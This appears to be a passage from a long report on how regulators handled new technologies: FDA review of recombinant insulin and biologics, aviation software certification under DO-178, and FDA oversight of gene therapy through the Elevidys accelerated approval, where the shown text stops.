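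To show that the product was human insulin, Lilly compared its amino acid sequence, crystal structure, effect on blood sugar in rabbits and other properties with those of insulin from human pancreases. It found no chemical, physical or biological difference. Lilly also looked for antibodies to bacterial proteins in 18,500 blood samples from about 3,400 patients and found no definite response. In one double-blind study of 243 patients, 121 switched from animal insulin to Humulin, and three months later their average daily dose had not changed.

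The FDA approved Humulin on 28 October, five and a half months after the application. Britain had approved it in August and West Germany earlier in October.

Much of the popular account of this review comes from Henry Miller, who says he was the medical reviewer and head of the evaluation team. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he compares the five-month review with an average of 30.5 months for new drugs at the time. Genetic Literacy Project's *Happy 43rd birthday, GMO insulin* (2025) gives the average as 31.5 months. The FDA's history pages confirm the five months but give no average. Junod names the division's director, chemist and medical director as the most active reviewers and does not mention Miller, so Miller's role may have been smaller than he suggests.

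In his best-known story, Miller writes that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, but his supervisor refused because "people will say we rushed it" if anything went wrong. When the supervisor went on holiday a month later, Miller took the papers to the division director, who signed. Junod confirms that the director, Sol Sobel, signed the approval letter, and the dates fit his account. Nobody else corroborates the supervisor's remark, though it matches the Breakthrough Institute's view that agencies fear blame for an approval more than for a delay.

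The comparison with the average also makes the FDA look better than it should, because an average new drug has little history in patients, whereas doctors had sixty years of experience with insulin. And the review period leaves out two years of preparation.

### A familiar drug made by a new method

Miller attributes the speed to the FDA's early decision that it needed no new regulatory paradigm. The agency was familiar with insulin and with medicines made with microorganisms, so it treated recombinant DNA as a refinement of familiar methods. Junod calls the same approach conservative. Humulin has the same amino acid sequence as the insulin the human body makes, but the FDA classed it as a new molecular entity and required a full application with clinical trials. Both descriptions can be right, because the FDA used an existing procedure but chose its most demanding version.

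The FDA wrote this approach down in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), a set of policies covering several federal agencies. The agency said that it would judge products on scientific evidence, without assumptions about how they were made, and that it needed no new administrative procedures. Many commenters asked why a company should need a new application for a recombinant product identical to a conventional one. The FDA replied that most such products would still need one, because the new method could introduce contaminants or change the molecule's structure. The first recombinant human growth hormone, for example, had one more amino acid than the natural version, which might have affected its activity or provoked an immune response.

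In practice, the manufacturing process still triggered a full review, which was reasonable while tests could not rule out a difference between two products. Reviewers in Sobel's division expected the FDA to accept shorter applications once experience showed that recombinant products carried no special risk.

With growth hormone, the older process soon proved more dangerous than the recombinant one. Until 1985 doctors treated children with growth hormone from the pituitary glands of human corpses. Early that year the FDA received three reports of young recipients with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder that contaminated tissue can transmit. The agency got the corpse-derived product off the US market by May and sped up its approval of the recombinant version. Junod counts 33 such cases in the United States, 35 in Britain and 74 in France, which used the old product for longer.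 Differences in how laboratories purified the hormone may explain part of the gap.

Applying an existing category to Humulin worked partly because insulin already belonged to it. The FDA also applied an existing category to genetically engineered animals, which it decided to regulate as "new animal drugs" under its 1938 law. Miller, a long-standing critic of such regulation, complains that the agency took more than twenty years to review a faster-growing salmon. The contrast with Humulin is still fair, because the FDA knew what evidence to expect for an injected hormone but had no comparable precedent for a fish.

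### Loosening the tie between process and product

By the late 1980s companies were making proteins much larger than insulin, often in mammalian cells. The FDA split their review between two offices, the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research. A 1991 agreement between them gave hormones such as insulin and growth hormone to the drug centre, regardless of how companies made them. Most other proteins from cell culture went to the biologics centre, while proteins purified from natural tissue went to the drug centre. The assignment of a class of protein did not change even if companies changed the method. Recombinant growth hormone was therefore a drug and recombinant erythropoietin a biologic, although both are human hormones made by engineered cells.

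The biologics rules suited horse serum better than they suited recombinant proteins. A company needed separate licences for the product and the factory, and any contractor that did a significant manufacturing step needed its own licence. The rules also tied each product to one manufacturing process, which discouraged companies from moving to a bigger plant or improving their methods.

The FDA loosened these rules in two steps in 1996. The first was guidance on comparability, which means showing that a product made by a changed process is similar enough to the old one for the original clinical evidence to still apply. The company tests structure and purity in the laboratory, then biological activity, and runs animal or human studies if doubts remain. Lilly had already done something similar for Humulin. In 1986 it stopped making insulin's two chains separately and began producing proinsulin,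 the single chain from which the body makes insulin, because this took fewer steps. Lilly repeated its identity tests on the new material, and the FDA approved the change that April.

The second step was the FDA's *Elimination of Establishment License Application* (1996), a rule that ended separate factory licences for four kinds of product, including therapeutic recombinant proteins and monoclonal antibodies (identical antibodies made by a single line of cells). The agency had first proposed to exempt any "well-characterized" biotechnology product, so that the rule could cover new products as science advanced. When companies asked what the phrase meant, the FDA concluded that it could not define the phrase clearly enough and listed the product types instead. This gave applicants certainty, but the FDA would have to amend the list to add a new type.

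The rule was final less than four months after it was proposed, and all seven comments supported it. It excluded vaccines because healthy people receive them, and blood products because a test of the finished product might miss an infection. The FDA had stopped requiring batch samples for recombinant proteins and antibodies a few months earlier, and in 1997 Congress extended the single licence to all biologics. The same law ended the batch testing of insulin, which dated from 1941. By then the FDA had to go through rulemaking each time a laboratory test improved, and its official insulin standard sometimes differed from the one in the US Pharmacopeia, the national reference book for medicines.

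In 2003 the FDA moved most therapeutic proteins, including antibodies, to its drug centre. The biologics centre kept vaccines, blood, and the cell and gene therapies that would raise newer problems, such as viral vectors and gene editing. Warner reported in *FDA Rewrites Rules on Biologics* that companies had wanted the move for years because they generally believed the drug centre cleared products more easily. The proteins that moved kept their biologics licences, so they had new reviewers under the same law.

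### Eprex

Recombinant erythropoietin gave doctors and regulators a lasting reason to be careful about comparability. Doctors inject it to treat anaemia in patients whose failing kidneys make too little of the natural protein. Johnson & Johnson sold a version outside the United States under the name Eprex. In 1998 the company replaced human albumin, a blood protein that had kept the drug stable in its container, with a detergent called polysorbate 80, because European regulators feared that human blood products might transmit disease. The erythropoietin molecule remained the same.

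Some patients then developed pure red cell aplasia, in which the bone marrow almost stops making red blood cells, and needed regular blood transfusions. Their immune systems had produced antibodies against the drug that also attacked the small amount of erythropoietin their own bodies still made. French doctors drew wide attention to the problem in 2002, and by 2004 doctors had reported about 175 cases in Eprex patients.

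Researchers have never fully agreed on the mechanism. One theory is that the new detergent drew chemicals out of the rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and another is that the protein clumped together. The injection route also mattered, because nearly all cases followed injections under the skin. The rate fell after the company coated the stoppers and doctors switched kidney patients to injections into a vein. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much each helped.

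At its worst, the reaction affected roughly 18 in every 100,000 patients treated for a year. A company that followed 1,000 patients for a year after such a change would have had about a one-in-six chance of seeing at least one case. Laboratory tests offered little more protection, because immune reactions to proteins are hard to predict from structure. Comparability testing can show that two versions of a protein are very similar, but regulators have to rely on doctors' reports after the product is on sale to detect a rare immune reaction.

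### Copies of a protein

The link between process and product also made proteins hard to copy. A 1984 law allows a company to sell a generic version of a small-molecule drug without repeating the original clinical trials if it shows that the generic has the same active ingredient and reaches the blood in the same way. The law applied to drugs but not to biologics, and even for a protein classed as a drug, it was difficult to prove that the active ingredient was the same.

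Makers of original biologics could point to Eprex and argue that if a company's own small change could harm patients, a rival's separate process was even riskier. Makers of copies could reply that the original companies also changed their processes, and that regulators often accepted those changes without new trials. Neither argument is conclusive. A company that changes its own process has records and samples from the old one, while a rival can only buy the finished product and try to infer how it was made.

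Europe's medicines agency finalised a guideline on "similar" biologics in 2005, and the European Commission approved the first one, a growth hormone called Omnitrope, in 2006. The FDA approved Omnitrope the same year, after a court ordered it to decide. It could do so only because growth hormone was legally a drug, and drug law let an applicant rely partly on studies of an earlier product. The United States still had no such route for antibodies and other proteins under the biologics law. So the old exclusion of hormones from that law, which rested on a low opinion of gland extracts, briefly gave insulin and growth hormone an easier path to competition than other proteins had.

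Congress created a route for approving copies of biologics in March 2010. The FDA can license a copy, called a biosimilar, if it has no clinically meaningful difference from the original in safety, purity or potency. If further evidence shows that patients can switch between the two without added risk, the FDA can also call the copy interchangeable, which lets pharmacists substitute it for the original. The FDA approved its first biosimilar in 2015, nine years after Europe did.

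The 2010 law also moved insulin and other hormone proteins from drug law to biologics law, after a ten-year transition. Until then, a copy of insulin still had to be approved under drug law and could not be a biosimilar, according to Healio's *FDA publishes final guidance to streamline biosimilar insulin development* (2020). On 23 March 2020 the FDA began treating the existing approvals as biologics licences. Pink Sheet's *Countdown To Transition* had counted 91 approvals due to move, 27 of them for insulins.

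The change required one last decision, which was whether insulin counted as a protein. The FDA's *Definition of the Term "Biological Product"* (2020) defined a protein as a chain of more than 40 amino acids with a specific sequence. Insulin has two linked chains, one of 21 amino acids and one of 30. One commenter argued that neither chain qualified, according to the law firm Katten, and the FDA answered that it would add the lengths of linked chains together.

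The first interchangeable insulin, Semglee, followed in July 2021, nearly 39 years after Humulin. The old legal category had prevented the FDA from declaring copies of insulin interchangeable, so pharmacists could not routinely substitute a cheaper one. It did not shut out competitors entirely, since Lilly won US approval under drug law in 2015 for Basaglar, its copy of the long-acting insulin Lantus. Patents and the cost of building a protein factory also limited the number of competitors, so it is hard to say how much earlier a more suitable legal category would have brought cheaper insulin.

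## Aircraft safety rules meet software, 1980 to 2011

In the 1980s airliners began to rely on computers for jobs that cables, gears and electrical circuits had done before. No test of a finished program could show that it was as reliable as the safety rules demanded, so regulators instead accepted evidence about how the manufacturer had written and checked it. The FDA did much the same with early recombinant proteins, tying them to their manufacturing process because laboratories could not fully analyse the finished product.

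### One in a billion

US rules for large airliners require catastrophic failures, those that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". FAA guidance defines this as a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour goes back to Concorde, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s British regulators estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that failures of on-board systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit for Concorde's systems of one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that no more than 100 system failures could destroy the aircraft and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA adopted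 this reasoning in 1982 and has never changed the number. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend it as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have only about a one-in-ten chance of ever seeing a given failure of this kind.

Engineers show that a design meets the target by starting from the failure rates of its parts. For example, an aircraft might lose control only if three separate hydraulic systems all fail. If each system has failed about once in 1,000 hours of service, the chance of all three failing in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or about one in a billion. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A burst tyre could cut all three hydraulic lines at once, so the FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely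 that failure is.

### Why software did not fit

Parts have failure rates because they wear out or break, and a program does neither. An error in a program is there from the first flight and does no harm until a particular combination of inputs exposes it. Running the same program on a second computer doesn't protect against the error, because both copies contain it and will give the same wrong answer at the same moment.

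Some engineers hoped to restore independence between failures by having separate teams write separate versions of a program. Experiments in the 1980s found that this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so different teams tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

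The remaining option was to test the finished program for long enough to measure its failure rate. If a program fails on average once in a billion hours, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−T/10⁹). To be 99 per cent confident that a program is at least this reliable, a tester has to run it without failure for so long that a program with exactly this failure rate would have only a 1 per cent chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−T/10⁹) equal to 0.01 gives a T of about 4.6 billion hours. One computer running continuously would need about 525,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,500 years, and in principle the test would have to start again after any change to the program.

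Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was stricter, at one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. They also examined a popular shortcut, in which testers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

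Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone with no prior opinion of a program who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. A company's good track record adds little to this. If its development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11/12 chance, or about 92 per cent, that it will succeed again. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could establish such high reliability for complex software until it had been in use for a very long time.

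These arguments show only that nobody can prove flight software reliable by testing. A program may still contain no dangerous error. Littlewood and Strigini objected to exempting software from the numerical targets that applied to everything around it. They preferred to design systems that rely less on software, and cited British nuclear guidance that barred anyone from claiming that a safety program would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The second shutdown system at Sizewell B served a similar purpose.

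### A standard for writing software

In *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the FAA told manufacturers that the document's probability methods did not in general apply to software, because "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. It referred them to DO-178, a software standard written by RTCA, a non-profit that advises the US government on aviation electronics, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The FAA accepts compliance with DO-178 as one way of satisfying the rules.

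The first version of DO-178, from January 1982, set out good practice for three classes of software: critical, essential and non-essential. According to *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), a talk by a Boeing engineer, applicants were expected to meet the document's intent, but it set no specific objectives. Users soon agreed that it needed revision. DO-178A followed in 1985 with much firmer requirements for the development process, but many companies were new to avionics software and did not know how to meet them. Elliott recalls that whole projects failed because applicants and authorities misunderstood each other, and that practice differed widely between regions.

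In 1992, DO-178B replaced the three classes with five design assurance levels. A manufacturer works out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed, and that determines the level. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts 66 objectives at the top level, covering areas such as plans, reviews, requirements, tests and change control. At the higher levels, people independent of the developers must do more of the checks.

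| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Rate allowed for such a failure, per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | Each condition in every decision (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 28 | No requirement |
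| E | None | No limit | 0 | No requirement |

The rates in the table come from the rules for aircraft systems. DO-178B itself sets no failure rate for software at any level.

### From a requirement to a test

Much of the work under DO-178B consists of linking requirements, design, code and tests so that a reviewer can trace them in either direction. For example, a simplified landing warning might be required to sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet and either the landing gear is up or the flaps are not set for landing. The designers turn this requirement into a precise condition, A and (B or C), where A means "below 500 feet", B "gear up" and C "flaps not set". A programmer writes a line of code for the condition, and a tester writes tests from the requirement rather than the code.

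The reviewer can check that every requirement has code and a test, and that every line of code has a requirement behind it. If a line has no requirement, either the requirements are incomplete or the program can do something nobody asked for.

At Level A the tests must also meet a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Each condition in a decision has to be shown to affect the result on its own, usually by changing that condition and holding the others still. The alarm has three conditions, so there are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

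| Test | A: below 500 feet | B: gear up | C: flaps not set | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | On |
| 2 | False | True | False | Off |
| 3 | True | False | False | Off |
| 4 | True | False | True | On |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the alarm changes, so A affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false values, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

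The weaker criteria would miss some simple mistakes. Tests 1 and 2 together give both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for Level B. But if the programmer forgot about the flaps and wrote "A and B", both tests would still pass, while Test 4 would catch the error.

Tests that satisfy MC/DC can also miss mistakes. If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C", the alarm would sound at cruising height whenever the flaps were up. All four tests would still pass, and they would satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code too. Replacing test 2 with one in which the aircraft is high, the gear is down and the flaps are not set would expose the error, and the four tests would still satisfy MC/DC. The criterion therefore guarantees some thoroughness, but two sets of tests that both satisfy it can differ in the mistakes they catch.

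Rushby points out that MC/DC serves two further purposes that DO-178B never states. It checks that the requirements are about as detailed as the code, because requirements-based tests could not otherwise exercise every branch. It also exposes code that no such test can reach.

### The A320 and its special conditions

DO-178 covered how manufacturers should write flight software, but not how an aircraft controlled through software should behave. That question became pressing with the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988 as the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. On earlier airliners, a mechanical link generally connected the pilot's control column to the hydraulics that moved the control surfaces. The A320's pilot moves a small stick beside the seat, and computers turn the movement into electrical commands. The computers also enforce limits, so in normal operation a pilot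 who pulls the stick all the way back will not stall the aircraft.

The FAA had written its general rules for aircraft with mechanical controls. The rules limited how many pounds of force a pilot should need to pull or turn a control wheel, which did not suit a stick moved with the wrist. They also covered how an aircraft behaved in a stall, which the A320's computers were designed to prevent. They barely covered corrupted commands, because lightning and radio transmitters do not interfere with commands sent through a steel cable.

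US regulations let the FAA fill such gaps with special conditions for a particular design, which must give a level of safety equal to that of the general rules. The special conditions join the ordinary rules in the certification basis, the list of requirements that the FAA sets in consultation with the manufacturer. The A320's special conditions covered the side stick, the protective limits and the integrity of the electrical signals, among other things. Airbus had to show that the stick forces suited every expected flight condition, and that the limits came in smoothly and still let the pilot manoeuvre hard enough. It also had to show that nothing could alter the control signals unintentionally, or that the aircraft would stay controllable if something did.

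The new controls did not delay approval for long. The A320 first flew in February 1987, European authorities certified it a year later, and the FAA followed in December 1988. Airbus had also avoided relying on one program. Five computers controlled the aircraft's pitch and roll. They were of two types, which came from different manufacturers and used different processors. Each computer had one channel to issue commands and another to check them, and the two channels ran different software. If all the computers failed, the pilots could still use mechanical links to the rudder and to the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The experiments of the 1980s found that separate versions of a program are not fully independent, but the mechanical links used no software and so could not share a programming error.

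Special conditions let a regulator approve a new design without waiting for a general rule, and they can be specific because they apply to one aircraft type. But each new design needs its own set. Regulators attached similar conditions to later fly-by-wire airliners, and Europe's regulator moved several of them into its general rules only in 2013, 25 years after the A320. The method also depends on somebody foreseeing the right hazards, a weakness that the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries later exposed.

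### New methods by annex

Programming methods changed faster than aircraft did, and by 2000 engineers were complaining that DO-178B didn't address the new ones. Elliott gives an example from object-oriented programming, in which programmers build programs from reusable parts called classes. A class for a stack of data might have operations to add an item, remove an item, and look at the top item without removing it. If an aircraft program never uses the third operation, DO-178B classifies that operation's code as dead, which is a defect. The standard was based on the assumption that a team wrote everything from scratch for one purpose.

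DO-178B let manufacturers propose an alternative method if it satisfied the intent of an objective. This was hard in practice because, as Rushby notes, the standard mostly did not state that intent. An applicant who replaced MC/DC with another form of thorough testing might unknowingly lose the check for unreachable code.

The FAA and its European counterpart asked for a revision of the standard in 2004, and a joint committee began work in 2005. The committee left most of the core text alone and added separate documents that modify the objectives for manufacturers who use a particular technique. *What is DO-178C?*, published by the programming tools company AdaCore, lists three of these supplements, which cover model-based development, object-oriented software and formal methods. A fourth new document sets out how to check the software tools that developers rely on.

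The object-oriented group had the hardest time. It started from a handbook that engineers from NASA, Boeing and other organisations had worked on from 2000 to 2005. Elliott writes that the group became the committee's "problem child" after two years of little progress, and that new members then abandoned the handbook. They based the supplement on the Liskov substitution principle, which says that whatever is true of a general class must also be true of any specialised version of it.

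Elliott illustrates the principle with a speed controller. The general class has an operation that raises the speed, after which the speed cannot be zero. Another part of the program relies on this when it divides distance by speed to calculate the time remaining. A programmer then writes a specialised controller that manages speed automatically, and in it the old operation does nothing. When the program calls that operation, the speed stays at zero and the division fails. This can't happen if the specialised class satisfies the principle, and engineers can then reuse some of the test results from the general class.

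Formal methods use mathematical proof to check software. The four tests of the landing alarm check only a sample of its behaviour, but a proof can cover every combination of height, gear position and flap setting. Under DO-178C a manufacturer can use proofs in place of some tests. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013), written partly by engineers from Airbus and Dassault Aviation, describes how both companies had already done so. However, Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong.

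The supplement on model-based development, in which engineers draw a working model of the software and often generate code from it, also caused trouble late in the process. A meeting in November 2010 was supposed to finish the standard, but that supplement still had problems, and some members were still objecting to the object-oriented one. RTCA published DO-178C in December 2011, and the FAA recognised it in 2013, which was 21 years after DO-178B.

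Annexes caused little disruption because companies using established methods could carry on almost as before. But agreeing on them took a long time, and each one still depended on somebody being able to trace the code to written requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that this is why neural networks fit the rules so badly.

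### Does a careful process make a safe aircraft?

The main criticism of DO-178 is that it measures compliance with a process rather than the dependability of the software. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argued that developers should state explicitly what they claim about a system's dependability and support those claims with evidence. Following a prescribed process does neither by itself. Rushby's 2006 talk *Scientific Certification* made a related complaint that standards of this type assume the prescribed processes achieve the safety goals, without any causal or evidential link between the two.

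The standard's objectives mostly concern correctness, meaning that the code meets its requirements. Software can do that and still contribute to an accident if the requirements are wrong. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain and a crosswind, and one main wheel leg touched down about nine seconds before the other. To prevent the thrust reversers and wing spoilers from deploying in the air, the software, as specified, held them back until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground. It did not detect this while one leg was still up and the tyres were sliding on water. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The crew's high landing speed and the weather also contributed.

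A second problem is the link between effort and failure rates. The rules require catastrophic failures to be a hundred times rarer than hazardous ones, but moving from Level B to Level A adds one objective and more independent checking. DO-178B doesn't explain why those additions should make failures a hundred times rarer. Rushby calls this a conundrum and says it has received little attention.

The most promising answer is that careful development raises the chance that a program contains no dangerous errors. If reviewers could be 99 per cent sure of that, and a flawed program would fail once in ten million hours, the overall risk would be 0.01 × 10⁻⁷, or one in a billion per hour. But nobody has measured how sure a reviewer should be after a program meets the 66 objectives. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that there was still little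 hard evidence, after 20 years of growing use, of how well the recommended practices worked. They also noted that people were using Littlewood and Strigini's own arguments to defend DO-178B, reasoning that if nobody could demonstrate the one-in-a-billion figure, the standard was right not to ask for it.

Defenders can point to the service record. In 2011, Rushby found no passenger crash that investigators had attributed to software error. Software had also prevented accidents. Crashes in which pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground had caused half of all aviation deaths, and warning systems that compare an aircraft's position with a terrain map had largely ended them.

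The record is strong enough to count as evidence. By the same calculation as before, 46 million flight hours without a crash caused by software would give 99 per cent confidence that such crashes happen less than once in ten million hours, which was Concorde's original limit for all systems together. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 15 years to fly 46 million hours. A successful airliner can therefore show from its service record that it meets the overall target, but only after its passengers have taken the risk. No record of this length can confirm the one-in-a-billion figure for each separate failure.

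It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to DO-178. Rushby lists other explanations, including thorough accident investigations, a small number of experienced companies, and aircraft designs that change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. The FAA also delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own engineers, whom it approves. Critics see a conflict of interest, while supporters say these engineers know the systems better than an outsider could. An industry with newer companies or faster-changing products could follow the same standard and get worse results.

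The record also depends on what counts as a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software followed its requirements, which let it act on a single sensor, so checking the code against those requirements would have found no error.

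## Gene therapy at the FDA, 1990 to 2026

Airliners fly so many hours that regulators can eventually check their judgement of flight software against its service record. The FDA has had no comparable record for gene therapy, which gives a patient's cells new or corrected genetic instructions. A trial may have only a few dozen patients, and harm can take years to appear.

The first approved US gene therapy trial began in September 1990. Doctors at the NIH took white blood cells from Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old with an inherited immune deficiency, added a working copy of her faulty gene and returned the cells to her. She also kept taking an enzyme drug for the disease, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped. In 1993 the FDA announced that it would regulate gene therapies as biologics. This required no new statute, but the agency based its expectations for trials on ordinary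 medicines.

### Getting a gene into a cell

Most gene therapies use a virus as a carrier, or vector, because viruses are good at entering cells. Engineers remove the genes that let the virus multiply and put the therapeutic gene in their place. Retroviruses insert their genes into the cell's chromosomes, so every descendant of that cell inherits the new gene. This suits blood stem cells, which keep dividing for life. Adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus that causes no known disease, mostly leaves its gene as a separate loop of DNA. The loop can work for years in muscle or nerve cells, which rarely divide, but is diluted as cells divide in growing tissues.

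Gene editing alters the DNA a patient already has. In the CRISPR method, a short piece of RNA called a guide matches about 20 letters of the target gene and leads a cutting enzyme there. The cell repairs the cut, and the repair changes the gene. Base editing, a newer form, converts one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. The editing tool breaks down within days, but its edits remain, including any it makes by mistake at similar sites elsewhere in the DNA.

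Gene therapy does not fit several assumptions made about ordinary drugs. Doctors can normally stop a drug if a patient reacts badly, but they cannot take back a virus after an infusion or undo an edit. A trial lasting months will catch most of the harm from a drug whose effects fade, but an inserted gene can cause cancer years later. Some inherited diseases affect only a few hundred people in the world, which makes it hard to enrol the hundreds or thousands of patients that companies usually expect. An edit may also suit only a single family's mutation, so a company cannot sell it to everyone as it would a drug.

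One infusion of an AAV therapy usually leaves the patient with antibodies that rule out a second, so a child who receives a weak therapy may lose the chance of a better one.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a disease in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. Diet and pills kept it under control. In September 1999 he joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which researchers hoped would lead to a treatment for babies with the fatal form. Doctors infused an adenovirus, a relative of common-cold viruses and unrelated to AAV, into the artery supplying his liver. His immune system reacted severely, his organs failed, and he died four days after the infusion.

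Gelsinger was the eighteenth patient and was in the group given the highest dose. The researchers had raised the dose from group to group, as drug trials usually do, and another patient had tolerated a similar amount. Raising doses in steps works well if side effects grow steadily with the dose, but an immune reaction to a virus can be mild in one person and fatal in another.

FDA inspectors found that the team had enrolled Gelsinger even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. The team had failed to promptly report liver reactions in earlier patients, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus. In January 2000 the FDA suspended all of the university's gene therapy trials. James Wilson, who led the research, had founded a company with a stake in the work. The university and a partner hospital later paid about $1 million to settle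 the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

Most of these failings violated existing rules, and better enforcement could have caught them. Reporting was poor well beyond Pennsylvania. When the NIH asked researchers who used adenoviruses for their records, it learned of 691 serious adverse events. The researchers had reported only 39 of them in the way its guidelines required.

### Leukaemia, years later

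Gene therapy trials in Paris and London for boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID) ran into a hazard that ordinary trial rules did not anticipate. Boys with this disease lack a gene that immune cells need to develop, and they usually die in infancy without treatment. Doctors removed stem cells from the boys' bone marrow, used a retrovirus to insert the missing gene, and put the cells back. Most of the boys gained a working immune system.

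Five of the 20 boys then developed leukaemia, and one of them died. The earliest case appeared about two years after treatment and the latest more than five years after, so a one-year trial would have looked successful, with no cancers. In most cases, the retrovirus had inserted itself near *LMO2*, a gene that can drive leukaemia, and the virus's own "on" switch had activated that gene. One such cell among the millions that doctors return to a patient is enough to start a cancer.

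In January 2003, after the second leukaemia case, the FDA placed all 27 US trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells on clinical hold, an order that stops a trial until the agency is satisfied. It then let trials resume case by case, and halted three again in 2005 after another leukaemia case in Paris. A transplant from a matched sibling cures most boys with SCID, but many have no matched sibling. The holds were hard on some of their families, because a one-in-four risk of leukaemia could still be better than the alternatives. The FDA's advisers accepted this and recommended keeping the gene therapy for boys who had no good transplant option.

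The lasting change was longer follow-up. In November 2006 the FDA advised companies to track participants for 15 years if the therapy might cause delayed harm, with yearly examinations for the first five years and yearly contact for the next ten. A 2020 update recommended 15 years for vectors that enter the chromosomes, up to 15 for gene editing and up to five for AAV vectors. The advice has proved useful. In 2022 the FDA approved Skysona, which uses a redesigned vector to treat a fatal childhood brain disease. By late 2024 doctors had found blood cancers in 7 of the 67 boys treated in its trials. Long follow-up can detect such harm, but it can't reverse the treatment.

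### Approvals and a new office

The first US approvals came in 2017, 27 years after the first trial. In August the FDA approved Kymriah, a leukaemia treatment made by adding a gene to each patient's own immune cells so that they attack the cancer. In the main trial, 83 per cent of 63 patients were in remission within three months. Each batch is different because it is made from one patient's cells, so the FDA approved the manufacturing process and a set of tests that each batch must pass. Luxturna, an AAV treatment for an inherited form of blindness, followed in December. Its main trial had 31 patients. No standard eye test captured the benefit, so researchers timed and scored patients as they walked an obstacle course in dim light.

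China had approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, and Europe had approved another gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012. The American delay harmed patients less than one might expect from those dates, since only one patient received Glybera commercially before its maker let the licence lapse in 2017.

The FDA gave cell and gene therapies their own office in 2002. In 2019 its leaders predicted that it would approve 10 to 20 of these therapies a year by 2025, and in March 2023 they expanded the office into the Office of Therapeutic Products. Three months later, the head of the centre that houses the office overruled its reviewers.

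### Elevidys

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack a working gene for dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Most can no longer walk by their early teens, and many die in their twenties or thirties. The instructions for dystrophin take up about 11,000 letters of DNA, but AAV can carry fewer than 5,000. So Sarepta Therapeutics designed a gene for a much shorter protein, micro-dystrophin, and sold the treatment as Elevidys at $3.2 million for a single infusion.

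Sarepta sought accelerated approval, which lets the FDA clear a treatment based on a surrogate, a laboratory measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Sarepta's surrogate was the amount of micro-dystrophin in the boys' muscles. There was some biological reason to expect the protein to help, since people with a natural, shortened dystrophin often have a milder disease. But micro-dystrophin does not occur naturally in people. A commentary from Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy (2023) objected that nobody knew whether it would improve function or how much of it a boy would need.

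A placebo-controlled trial of 41 boys had been inconclusive. Treated boys did no better overall than those given a placebo on a 34-point scale of movements such as standing, jumping and climbing a step, but those aged four and five seemed to benefit. Statisticians distrust such findings because a researcher who looks at enough subgroups will find an apparent benefit in one by luck. If a treatment does nothing, testing five independent subgroups at the usual 5 per cent level gives a 23 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result.

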